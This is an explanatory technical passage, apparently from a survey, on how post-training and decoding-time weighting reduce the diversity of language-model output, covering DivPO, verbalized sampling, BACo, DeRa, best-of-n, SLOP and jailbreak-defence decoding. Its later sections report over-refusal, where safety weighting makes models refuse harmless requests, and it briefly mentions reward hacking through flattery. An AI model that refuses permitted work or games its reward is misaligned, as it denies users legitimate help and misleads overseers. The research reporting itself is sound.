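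Yang and colleagues' evidence on temperature is indirect, because it measures accuracy on science and maths questions. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped cutting off unlikely tokens, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent for the Llama-3-70B base model, but only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent for the Instruct version, which had fewer alternatives to sample. They say the drop is typically below 10 per cent for post-trained models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy.

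Low variety is often desirable for arithmetic or factual questions, because the model may be concentrating its probability on the one correct answer. Low variety also makes results more consistent. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer per question, the standard deviation of accuracy was 16 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 28 points for its base model.

### Fine-tuning often removes more than preference training

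Yang and colleagues measured story generation at each stage of post-training in one set of models. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From there, DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method, each lowered it to 2.17. Fine-tuning therefore removed about 0.54 nats of entropy per token, and preference training only about 0.08. In these models, moving λ from 0 to 1 accounts for only a small part of the lost entropy. Repeated rounds of DPO with fresh samples preserved some of the variety, whereas online DPO had the opposite effect in the persona test.

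How much fine-tuning and DPO each narrow the output varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15 and 26 per cent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a "Think" and an "Instruct" version of one model on 15 tasks. Fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in the Think version and 38 per cent in the Instruct version, which then lost more to DPO. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think version's diversity.

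Fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model, however. Skobelev and colleagues compared the probability that two responses to the same prompt match for models and for people. In three of four instruction-tuned models, survey answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human answers. For programming problems, they measured how similar the code was. The ratio of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Whether fine-tuning narrows a model therefore depends partly on how varied the examples are. The Think model's large loss of diversity fits this explanation, because its examples came from only two teacher models.

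How much preference training narrows text also depends on the task. Kirk and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summaries but did not meaningfully change it in instruction following.

### Preference training that rewards variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how developers select the pairs:

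1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses close to the highest score in one group and those close to the lowest in another. A threshold ρ sets how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.
3. Choose the most unusual response from the high-scoring group and reject the most common one from the low-scoring group.
4. Train on these pairs as in ordinary DPO.

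A response can count as unusual if the model assigns it a low probability, if its words are rare in the sample, or if another language model rates it as unusual. At ρ = 0, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

In the persona test, online DivPO raised the share of unique attributes to 54.1 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for online DPO, and 99.8 per cent of its replies were still valid. In a second task, which asked for five keywords for a story title, DivPO at ρ = 30 per cent produced 74.6 per cent more unique words than DPO but scored 6.4 per cent lower on quality.

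The gain was smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's keywords to the same untrained Llama model, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories per title:

| Source of the keywords | Unique words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

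At ρ = 30 per cent, the stories had 15 per cent more unique words than with DPO, and their reward was 2 per cent lower. The count measures only wording, so it does not show how much the plots differed.

Other methods change the objective. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a method by Chung and colleagues that gives unique answers more weight, and another, CRPO, that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward.

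### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training or access to the model's probabilities. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The idea is that a narrowed model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but when asked for five it gives a typical list, which contains different jokes. The user can also ask for responses below a given probability, and lower limits gave more variety.

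*Verbalized Sampling* compares prompts on GPT, Gemini, Claude and other models, with 30 responses per topic. Diversity here is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, as a percentage:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

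Asking for a list accounts for most of the basic method's gain, about two thirds for poems, 60 per cent for stories and 90 per cent for jokes. Human raters also found that the list gave most of the gain for jokes, scoring diversity at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, the plain list barely raised their score, from 2.74 to 2.76, while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

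*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling.

The basic version of verbalized sampling somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, though less so in larger models. Adding step-by-step reasoning avoided most of this loss and raised quality in the larger models, but it makes each response take longer to generate. Requesting very long lists of responses also reduces quality, so the experiments generated only five at a time.

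### Switching between the two models

Base-aligned model collaboration (BACo) runs a base model and its post-trained version together and takes each word from one of them. The best-performing rule has three steps:

1. If the post-trained model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, use the post-trained model.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, sample from the base model.
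3. In all other cases, use the post-trained model.

A low top probability suggests that several continuations are plausible, so the base model adds variety at those points. With a higher threshold, more words come from the base model. A λ between 0 and 1 would instead blend the two models at every token.

Wang and colleagues tested BACo mainly on Llama-3-8B, with 11 diversity measures and two quality measures. They varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality and measured the area under the curve. BACo's average area was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the best competing method and 0.19 for the post-trained model at different temperatures. They also calculated each method's share of the best combinations of diversity and quality that any method reached. The post-trained model had the larger share overall, 39 per cent against 33 for BACo. They attribute this to long, poor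 texts at high temperatures, which inflate measures of diversity in wording. On measures of diversity in meaning, BACo had the larger share, 41 per cent against 29.

One baseline blended the two models' next-token probabilities, which is close to using a fractional λ. Another pooled complete responses from both models. Each contributed at most 1.5 per cent of the best combinations, although both may have had fewer settings to vary.

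Much of the measured gain comes from including a base model. On one benchmark, switching at random between a base model and a post-trained one had an area of 0.45, close to the best rule's 0.47, but most of the added variety was in wording. Switching between two post-trained models scored only 0.01.

In a test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues set BACo's threshold so that its average reward matched that of min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. The gain in diversity was modest, with 15 per cent of BACo's generations falling in the range the researchers considered genuinely diverse, compared with 8 per cent for min-p.

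Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the post-trained model at settings that gave the two nearly equal reward scores. They judged BACo's outputs more diverse in 79 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark and 64 per cent on another, though their agreement on diversity was only fair. They also rated the quality of BACo's outputs higher. But the post-trained model's reward was 5.9 at these settings, compared with 7.6 in the test of default settings, so the annotators may not have seen its best outputs.

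High thresholds can also cause one model to end responses too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these responses by their length and restarting them.

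## Raising the weight on helpfulness or reward at decoding time

Mixing in a base model lowers the preference weight λ below 1, which recovers variety. Raising λ above 1 reduces variety by exaggerating whatever preference training changed. People do this in the hope of getting more helpful responses without further training. Other methods use a reward instead of comparing two models. They add a reward score to each candidate token, or generate several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward. All of these methods approximate a tilted distribution, but their errors differ, which affects how much variety remains.

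### Combining the logits of two models

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) is the method that Liu and colleagues built on the correspondence between λ and the training penalty. The program generates a response as follows:

1. Run the reference model and the trained model on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Combine their logits for every token as λ · trained + (1 − λ) · reference.
3. Apply the softmax, draw a token and append it to the text.
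4. Repeat until the model produces its end marker.

At λ = 2, the combined logits are twice the trained model's logits minus the reference model's. At λ = 10, they are ten times the trained model's minus nine times the reference model's, so an accidental difference of 0.5 between the two models' logits becomes 5.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their logits avoids this but performed worse. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using DeRa to find a promising weight and then retraining once with the matching penalty.

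"Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models" tests how well DeRa imitates retraining by comparing it with models trained separately at the penalties corresponding to its weights. In a simple test, a small summarisation model received a reward of 0 for summaries within a set range of lengths and −1 for all others. As the weight λ rose, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. The quality of the summaries fell in both cases, as judged by Google's language model PaLM 2.

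Raising λ in this test should make the summaries more alike in length, but not necessarily in wording. Every summary of an acceptable length has the same reward, so as λ rises, the exact tilted distribution removes the others and leaves the acceptable ones in their original proportions. A high weight collapses outputs only when their rewards differ.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts, a learned reward model and a training penalty of 0.1. The weight divides this penalty, so weights of 2, 5 and 10 correspond to penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. PaLM 2 compared the models' summaries of 1,000 posts in pairs. Weights above 1 raised the win rate, which suggests that the original penalty was too strong. Retraining the models confirmed this. For a model trained with DPO, the best weights were below 1.

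Liu and colleagues also compared DeRa with the retrained models on pairs of summaries that people had ranked, counting how often each model assigned the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. The results were close at low weights, but the gap widened as λ increased. Similar win rates therefore do not show that the two distributions match, and a diversity result for a retrained model may not apply to DeRa at the same nominal weight. Win rates also don't measure diversity, because a model that gave the same good summary every time would lose no points.

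In printed examples, the highest weights produced faulty text. In one experiment, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. With a very small weight it invented points, and at λ = 2 it wrote a faithful paragraph. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. In another example, Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, answered a question about making a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still gave a warning, but words ran together, even though sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens.

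### The same weight inside one model

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) insert one extra layer at the start of a language model and apply preference training only to that layer, so they don't need to store two separate models. Text passes through the network once with the new layer and once without it, and the program combines the two sets of logits using λ. The results below include Arena-Hard, where another language model judges responses to difficult user requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

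| λ | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard win rate | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 57.0% | 8.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 60.1% | 30.5% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 60.7% | 45.1% | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 29.8% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 65.5% |

Weights above 1 raised the judge's ratings of the responses but made both models worse at mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the second turn of a conversation also fell, from 6.7 out of 10 at λ = 1 to 5.6 at λ = 2. Some of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with an automatic judge, Llama-3.1-8B's raw win rate rose from 17.9 to 21.1 per cent over the same range, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 20.5 to 20.9 per cent.

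The table does not show whether the models lost variety. Zhu and colleagues always chose the most likely token, so at any given weight, repeated runs would give the same response to the same prompt. The fall on GSM8K means that these responses became less accurate.

### Adding a reward score to each token

Reward-guided decoding needs only one language model and something that scores its candidate tokens:

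new log-probability = log p(token | text so far) + b · score(token) + constant

Here b is the reward weight. People judge complete responses, but the program has to score unfinished ones, so a token's score has to predict the reward of the texts that could follow it.

Diversity depends on how guidance predicts the reward of an unfinished response. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads equally often to rewards of 0 and 2. Both have a mean reward of 1, so guidance based on the mean leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at any weight b. Exact tilting of the distribution over whole responses instead scales each opening's probability in proportion to its average of exp(b · reward), which a few excellent responses can dominate. This favours the second opening by a factor of about 1.5 at b = 1 and 74 at b = 5. Guidance based on the mean can therefore preserve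 openings that exact tilting would almost eliminate.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use token scores to adapt a model to individual users, some of whom may want expert answers and others elementary ones. PAD stands for personalised alignment at decoding time. Its reward model is a language model that has learned to represent general features of a response, plus a small component that turns a user's stated preference into a weight for each feature. At every position, the base model proposes its K most likely tokens. The program scores each one as

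score = Σ (preference weight for a feature) × (log-ratio for that feature)

and adds the score to the base model's log-probability. The log-ratio compares the reward model after training with the model it started from. If there is only one feature, and the base model is also that starting point, this is the DeRa formula restricted to K tokens. In general, the base model can be a third model, so a reward model trained once can steer several generators.

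Considering only the base model's K most likely tokens prevents the reward from promoting a token that the base model gives very low probability. A large weight can still put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring candidate, so this limit doesn't prevent a loss of diversity. It also excludes unusual but sensible tokens outside the top K, whatever the weight.

### Keeping the best of several responses

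Best-of-n sampling treats the language model as a black box. It generates n independent responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The number n has a similar function to an explicit weight, which this method lacks.

To see why, let u(y) be the share of the model's responses with a lower reward than y. A response wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u(y)^(n−1). If no two responses have the same reward, the distribution of winners is

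p_n(y) = p(y) · n · u(y)^(n−1)

This is a tilted distribution whose "reward" is log u(y) and whose weight is n − 1. Unlike ordinary tilting, it depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so a response that is far better than the rest has no advantage over one that is barely better. No response can become more than n times as likely as before.

Averaging log( n · u^(n−1) ) over the winners gives the KL divergence from the original model:

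KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper limit when rewards can tie. It grows slowly, from 1.20 nats at n = 8 to 3.17 nats at n = 64.

The entropy of the winners is the average of −log p(y) over them, minus this KL divergence. If the reward is unrelated to how probable a response is, the average does not change, and entropy falls by exactly the KL divergence. For a model with 3,300 equally likely responses, best-of-64 would reduce the effective number to about 140. Entropy falls further if common responses tend to get higher rewards, and falls less or even rises if rare ones do.

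The variety of meanings can disappear much sooner than the variety of wordings. Suppose a model gives answer A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, each in many different wordings. Suppose the reward model ranks every wording of C above every wording of B, and every wording of B above every wording of A.

| n | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Entropy of the answer (nats) |
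|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 25% | 39% | 36% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.4% | 16% | 83% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | below 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 0.13 |

As in the three-item illustration for guidance, entropy in this invented example rises slightly while the favoured answer is still rare, then falls sharply. If all wordings of C have the same reward, they keep their original proportions however large n becomes. The actual KL divergence then levels off at log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the upper limit keeps growing. A token-level diversity score might hardly change in this case, even though two of the three answers no longer appear.

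Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(b · reward), so the size of the difference in reward matters again. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) review the theory behind both versions in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. Ordinary best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution under certain simplifying assumptions but need not match it for a finite number of samples. For soft best-of-n, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the sampler's distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a fixed b, generating more candidates therefore brings the sampler closer to the tilted distribution instead of favouring high rewards more and more strongly.

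### What theory predicts above λ = 1

For an ideally trained model, a large enough λ concentrates probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. At a moderate weight such as 2, entropy can fall or rise, depending on how common the highly rewarded responses were in the reference model.

Amplifying the preference signal also amplifies typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, which makes a fall in diversity more likely. In the earlier example based on *Verbalized Sampling*, this bias raised the probability ratio between two equally useful answers from 4 to 16 at λ = 1. The ratio would be 64 at λ = 2 and 4,096 at λ = 5.

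The prediction is less certain for DeRa because it combines the models one token at a time, which can preserve either more or less variety than tilting whole responses. Real models also start to produce nonsense at high weights, which can hide a loss of useful variety. In an invented example, there are two sensible next tokens, A and B, and a thousand nonsensical ones. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.499 and each nonsensical token one in a million. The trained model gives A 0.55, B 0.44 and each nonsensical token one in 100,000.

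| λ | Nonsensical tokens, total | A's share of the sensible tokens | Entropy of all tokens (nats) | Entropy of the sensible tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9% | 61% | 1.55 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 6.90 | 0.56 |

Training accidentally made the nonsensical tokens ten times as likely. That is harmless at λ = 1, but at λ = 5 the factor becomes 100,000. Total entropy rises more than eightfold, while the choice between A and B becomes less balanced. Diversity measured by distinct-n or self-BLEU would probably rise too. Higher measured diversity at λ = 5 or 10 is therefore not evidence that the model offers more useful alternatives, especially since DeRa's printed examples already contain damaged text at those weights.

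Raising λ above 1 is predicted to reduce the diversity of text from pairs of reference and preference-trained language models, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Liu and colleagues measured rewards, win rates and accuracy but not the diversity of responses to the same prompt, and Zhu and colleagues chose tokens without any randomness. Others have measured a loss of diversity between λ = 0 and λ = 1. This makes a further loss above 1 plausible, but it does not show how large the loss would be, or even whether diversity would fall at a moderate weight such as 2.

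### Diversity measured under reward steering

Sargood and colleagues did measure diversity while increasing the strength of a reward, but in a different kind of language model, one that generates all 128 tokens of a text together in eight steps and takes no prompt. The reward was low perplexity under a separate language model, so it favoured predictable text. Computing the true reward during generation can take a lot of computation, so they steered with substitutes that need less. One was a combination of four automatic scores, fitted to 256 texts with known rewards. Another was the single score that best matched the true reward.

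They generated 256 texts per setting and repeated each setting five times. Strength here means the size of an adjustment the program makes after each generation step, and does not correspond to λ.

| Steering | Strength | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.5 | 0.232 |
| Linear combination of scores | 0.015 | 89.9 | 0.239 |
| Linear combination of scores | 0.03 | 87.8 | 0.245 |
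| Linear combination of scores | 0.06 | 86.3 | 0.250 |
| Linear combination of scores | 0.125 | 84.8 | 0.256 |
| Single best score | 0.125 | 108.4 | 0.216 |

With the fitted combination, overlap rose steadily as the texts became more predictable. The loss of diversity was small, with Self-BLEU increasing by about a tenth and all 256 texts remaining different from one another. Self-BLEU measures only overlap in wording. A reward for predictable text directly favours common phrases, so a reward for helpfulness might reduce diversity by a larger or smaller amount.

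Steering with the single score made the texts less predictable and less alike. The worse perplexity suggests that the texts were deteriorating, but on self-BLEU alone this would look like a gain in diversity, as in the example with nonsensical tokens.

One of the four combined scores was the entropy of the words within a text. Sargood and colleagues included it because a generator can lower perplexity by repeating itself. The entropy score discourages repetition within each text but does not compare texts with one another, so it could not prevent a generator from producing the same varied text every time.

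The best-of-n results show a much sharper drop in diversity, to 82 different texts at n = 8 and 17 at n = 64, but they are weak evidence that best-of-n itself narrows the output. The unsteered generator produced 256 different texts out of 256, so winners chosen from fresh candidates should almost never coincide. The program probably created the duplicates by drawing candidates repeatedly from one limited pool. If 256 selections share a pool of 256 texts, about 78 different winners should appear with 8 candidates per selection and about 18 with 64, close to the reported numbers. Duplicates also inflate self-BLEU, which reached 0.99 at n = 64.

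A sound test of best-of-n would draw new candidates for every output. Producing fifty outputs at n = 64 would then require generating 3,200 responses per prompt, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

### Rewards and preference models for images

Preference weights work for images too. The sampler can run a reference diffusion model and a preference-tuned copy at each step, then combine their noise predictions as

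guided prediction = reference + λ · (preference-tuned − reference)

Both models receive the prompt, so this amplifies the changes made by preference training, not the effect of the prompt. Whether it makes the pictures less varied depends on the training. Suppose each model's pictures follow a bell curve with the same mean, and the standard deviation is 1 for the reference model and 0.8 for the tuned model. The tilted distribution then has a standard deviation of 0.69 at λ = 2 and 0.51 at λ = 5. If preference training had only shifted the pictures, a higher weight would shift them further and leave their spread unchanged. These figures describe the tilted distribution, and the sampler may reduce variety further, as it does with classifier-free guidance.

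Sargood and colleagues also steered an image generator directly with reward models. The generator was trained only on ImageNet classes, so a text prompt, such as one for a school bus on a tree-lined street, affects the image only through the reward. With a fixed mixture of four image rewards, their diversity-adjusted cost Q fell from 0.31 at strength 3 to 0.24 at strength 5 and 0.22 at strength 8. Because the diversity penalty in Q is never below 1, the falling cost means that reward kept rising, but it does not show whether the images became more alike.

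At strength 8, the rewards also overshot their target. The KL divergence between the intended and actual reward distributions, estimated with bell curves, rose from 0.04 at strength 3 to 1.42 at strength 8. Although Q improved, the generator moved away from the tilted distribution that steering was meant to produce.

### Reward hacking is a separate problem

A model can lose diversity without exploiting its reward. If people prefer one answer to all others, a model that always gives that answer has a high true reward and no variety. A model can also exploit a flawed reward and remain diverse, for example by flattering users in many different ways. Raising the weight can cause both problems, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

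*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* addresses reward hacking by weighting the reference model as well as the reward:

π(y) ∝ p(y)^a · exp( b · r(y) )

The exponent a acts like an inverse temperature. When a = 1 and b is above 0, the formula is ordinary reward tilting. Setting a above 1 favours responses that are likely under the reference model, while setting it between 0 and 1 reduces that model's influence. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) extends the formula to several language models and reward models, each with its own weight.

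Wang and colleagues choose the weights using a small set of questions with known answers. The program samples several responses to each question and records every model's score for each response. It then adjusts the weights to increase the expected share of correct responses. If a reward model is often wrong, its weight falls. If it is wrong more often than chance, its weight can become negative, so a high score counts against a response.

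One test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures paired a model that answered 63.4 per cent correctly with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. Blindly following a poor reward model pulled accuracy down towards that model's level. The calibrated combination generally did at least as well as the better of the two models. On GSM8K, four small language models scored one another's solutions, with 200 questions used for calibration. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the candidates, average accuracy was 44.1 per cent without selection, 63.2 per cent with the strongest best-of-n baseline and 64.2 per cent with SLOP sampling. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, best-of-n did slightly better than SLOP.

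None of these tests measures the diversity of responses. Wang and colleagues use "diversity" to mean differences between the scoring models, which help because independent errors tend to cancel out. Calibration can reduce the variety of responses. If the combined score usually identifies the correct answer, larger weights make sampling more like always choosing the top candidate, so accuracy keeps improving as variety disappears. Wang and colleagues note that the best weights may therefore be infinite, and include an optional penalty on large weights. In one GSM8K setting, the calibrated weight on a single model's score was 35. A version that always picks the highest-scoring candidate raised Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy to 66.0 per cent.

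The exponent a could also protect variety. Suppose a reward contains a typicality bias, so that r(y) = u(y) + s · log p(y), where u(y) is real usefulness and s is the strength of the bias. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p(y)^(a + b·s) · exp( b · u(y) ). Setting a = 1 − b·s cancels the bias exactly, so equally useful answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. With s = 0.3 and b = 2, this gives a = 0.4. Calibration on questions with one correct answer would not find this value, because such calibration does not reward a second good response.

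## Raising the weight on safety at decoding time

Developers can amplify caution in much the same way as helpfulness, by exaggerating the difference between a more cautious prediction and a less cautious one. They usually do this to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get past a model's safety training. This could reduce variety because the model may also start refusing harmless requests, and refusals are nearly all alike.

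### Where the safety signal comes from

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, start from an observation about successful jailbreaks. Even when "Sure" is the most likely first word of the reply, words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the top candidates. To raise their probability, Xu and colleagues make an "expert" copy of the model by fine-tuning it on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. The program then considers only tokens that rank highly in both models and gives each one the score

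score = p_original + α · (p_expert − p_original)

The method rescales the scores to sum to one and draws a token. After the first few tokens it returns to ordinary sampling, because applying the contrast throughout could make replies too cautious and would take more computation.

The score equals the original model's probability at α = 0 and the expert's at α = 1. Unlike the tilted distribution, this formula uses probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it can rule out a token. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 in the original model and 0.1 in the expert, its score reaches zero at α = 1.125.

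Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, need only one model. They run it once with a normal system prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt that describes a harmful assistant, then compute

logit = logit with the normal prompt − α · logit with the reverse prompt

This is classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt, in different notation. Factoring out 1 − α shows that the guidance weight γ and the temperature both equal 1/(1 − α). Both are therefore 2 when α is 0.5, and 5 when α is 0.8. The temperature made no difference in Zhong and colleagues' tests because they always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the higher temperature would add variety and could hide a loss of variety caused by the guidance.

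ROSE raised the safety scores of two Alpaca models by up to 13.98 points, as judged by ChatGPT. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the average gain was only about one point. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general usefulness, rose by 5.96 points.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, use the same formula but replace the handwritten prompts with optimised ones. Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless replies was 71.4 per cent with an ordinary safety prompt, 84.4 per cent with a handwritten opposite prompt as the contrast and 92.4 per cent with the optimised pair. Usefulness changed little in two of the three models they checked. The third, Guanaco-7B, saw its win rate against an older OpenAI model fall from 92 to 85 per cent, but with 100 prompts this could be chance.

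Safety rose and then fell as the weight α increased. Zhao and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.7 to 2. They explain that a large α also suppresses sensible tokens. The conversion to γ supports this, because at α = 1 only the ratio between the two predictions matters, and a nonsensical token can have the highest ratio.

In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) shift the model's internal activations in a direction derived from examples of safe answers and move its predictions away from those of a deliberately unsafe model. Together, these changes reduced the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 20.0 to 2.7 per cent for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 65.0 to 21.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. The drop from 21.6 to 1.1 per cent for Llama-2 on their own HarmEval dataset is weaker evidence, because they also used HarmEval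 to build the method.

### How refusals replace other answers

Developers often want uniform refusals to harmful requests. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that safety requires similar outputs, while creative uses benefit from varied ones. The loss of variety becomes a concern when refusals replace answers to harmless requests.

Refusals are formulaic. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the most common opening phrase accounts for about 1 per cent of replies to normal instructions but over 20 per cent of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions begin with "I cannot provide information". These figures compare replies to different requests, so they do not directly measure how much replies to the same request vary. But if a model refuses many different requests in the same words, its refusals of any one request are unlikely to vary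 much.

Safety training can avoid this uniformity. In the same paper, models trained on safe replies written for each prompt did not collapse to one fixed output. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) links the uniformity to repetitive training examples and finds that models fine-tuned on such examples also tend to refuse harmless requests.

A safety weight can quickly turn varied answers into refusals, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 5 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely answers. Suppose each unit of safety weight multiplies the odds of refusal by 4, which happens in the tilted distribution if all the answers have the same log-ratio and the refusal's is higher by log 4.

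| Safety weight | Refusals | Useful answers in ten attempts | Effective number of different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.5 | 97 |
| 1 | 17% | 8.3 | 71 |
| 2 | 46% | 5.4 | 24 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.3 | 5 |

The effective number falls from 97 to 5 even though the 100 answers remain equally likely relative to one another. At weight 3, the answers still cover as wide a range as before, but a user has to ask more than four times on average to get one. Evaluations that give a diversity score for all replies therefore need to report the refusal rate and a separate score for non-refusals as well.

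If the answers have different log-ratios, the weight also changes their relative probabilities. For example, safety training might make answers with warnings more likely, and a high weight would then make answers without warnings rare.

### Over-refusal under a fixed weight

Banerjee and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their own method on Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

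| Method | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, HEx-PHI | MMLU score | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 49.1% | 46.9 | 17.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.9% | 6.4% | 45.7 | 80.3% |
| SafeInfer | 2.7% | 3.6% | 46.5 | 20.1% |

SafeDecoding made over-refusal more than four times as common but hardly changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A stable score on a standard ability test is therefore poor evidence that a safety weight leaves ordinary use unaffected.

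The XSTest figures warrant some caution because the paper's definition of over-refusal is confusing. It appears to count fully compliant replies as refusals, yet Banerjee and colleagues treat higher values as worse. They were also testing a competing method, and the size of the increase may depend on the settings they chose for it.

Banerjee and colleagues varied the size of the shift in the model's activations and found that over-refusal and unsafe replies were both lowest when the shift was moderate. With larger shifts, over-refusal increased and unsafe replies became slightly more common. They held the weight on the unsafe model's predictions constant, so the test does not show how over-refusal changes with that weight.

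*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence on newer models, measuring refusals on three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones. SSD combines a model with a safety-trained expert, SelfCD always makes refusal less likely, and AdaCD, the paper's own method, adapts to the request. The table gives average refusal rates.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, harmless | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Gemma-2-9B, harmless | Gemma-2-9B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, harmless | Qwen3-8B, harmful |
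|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 99.3% | 41.2% | 99.7% | 14.8% | 99.4% |
| SSD | 72.0% | 99.9% | 40.9% | 99.9% | 16.2% | 99.8% |
| SelfCD | 19.9% | 91.5% | 36.5% | 94.5% | 8.7% | 93.4% |
| AdaCD | 16.6% | 99.1% | 33.0% | 99.9% | 7.9% | 99.7% |

On Llama-3-8B, SSD more than doubled refusals of harmless requests but raised refusals of harmful ones by less than one percentage point. It had little effect on the other two models, so how much a method increases over-refusal can vary greatly from model to model. The rates are high even without any intervention, partly because researchers chose harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

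### Why one weight does not suit every request

In the invented example, suppose the model also receives a harmful request, which it refuses 60 per cent of the time at weight 0. If each unit of weight again multiplies the odds of refusal by 4, the model refuses this request 86, 96 and 99 per cent of the time at weights 1, 2 and 3. At weight 3, it also refuses the harmless request 77 per cent of the time.

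The conflict would almost disappear if the safety signal distinguished the two requests well. With a multiplier of only 1.2 for the harmless request, the model would refuse it 8 per cent of the time at weight 3. Xu and colleagues rely on the expert and the original model agreeing on harmless requests, which would leave little difference to amplify. But the over-refusal figures suggest that the two models often disagree on harmless requests that look suspicious.

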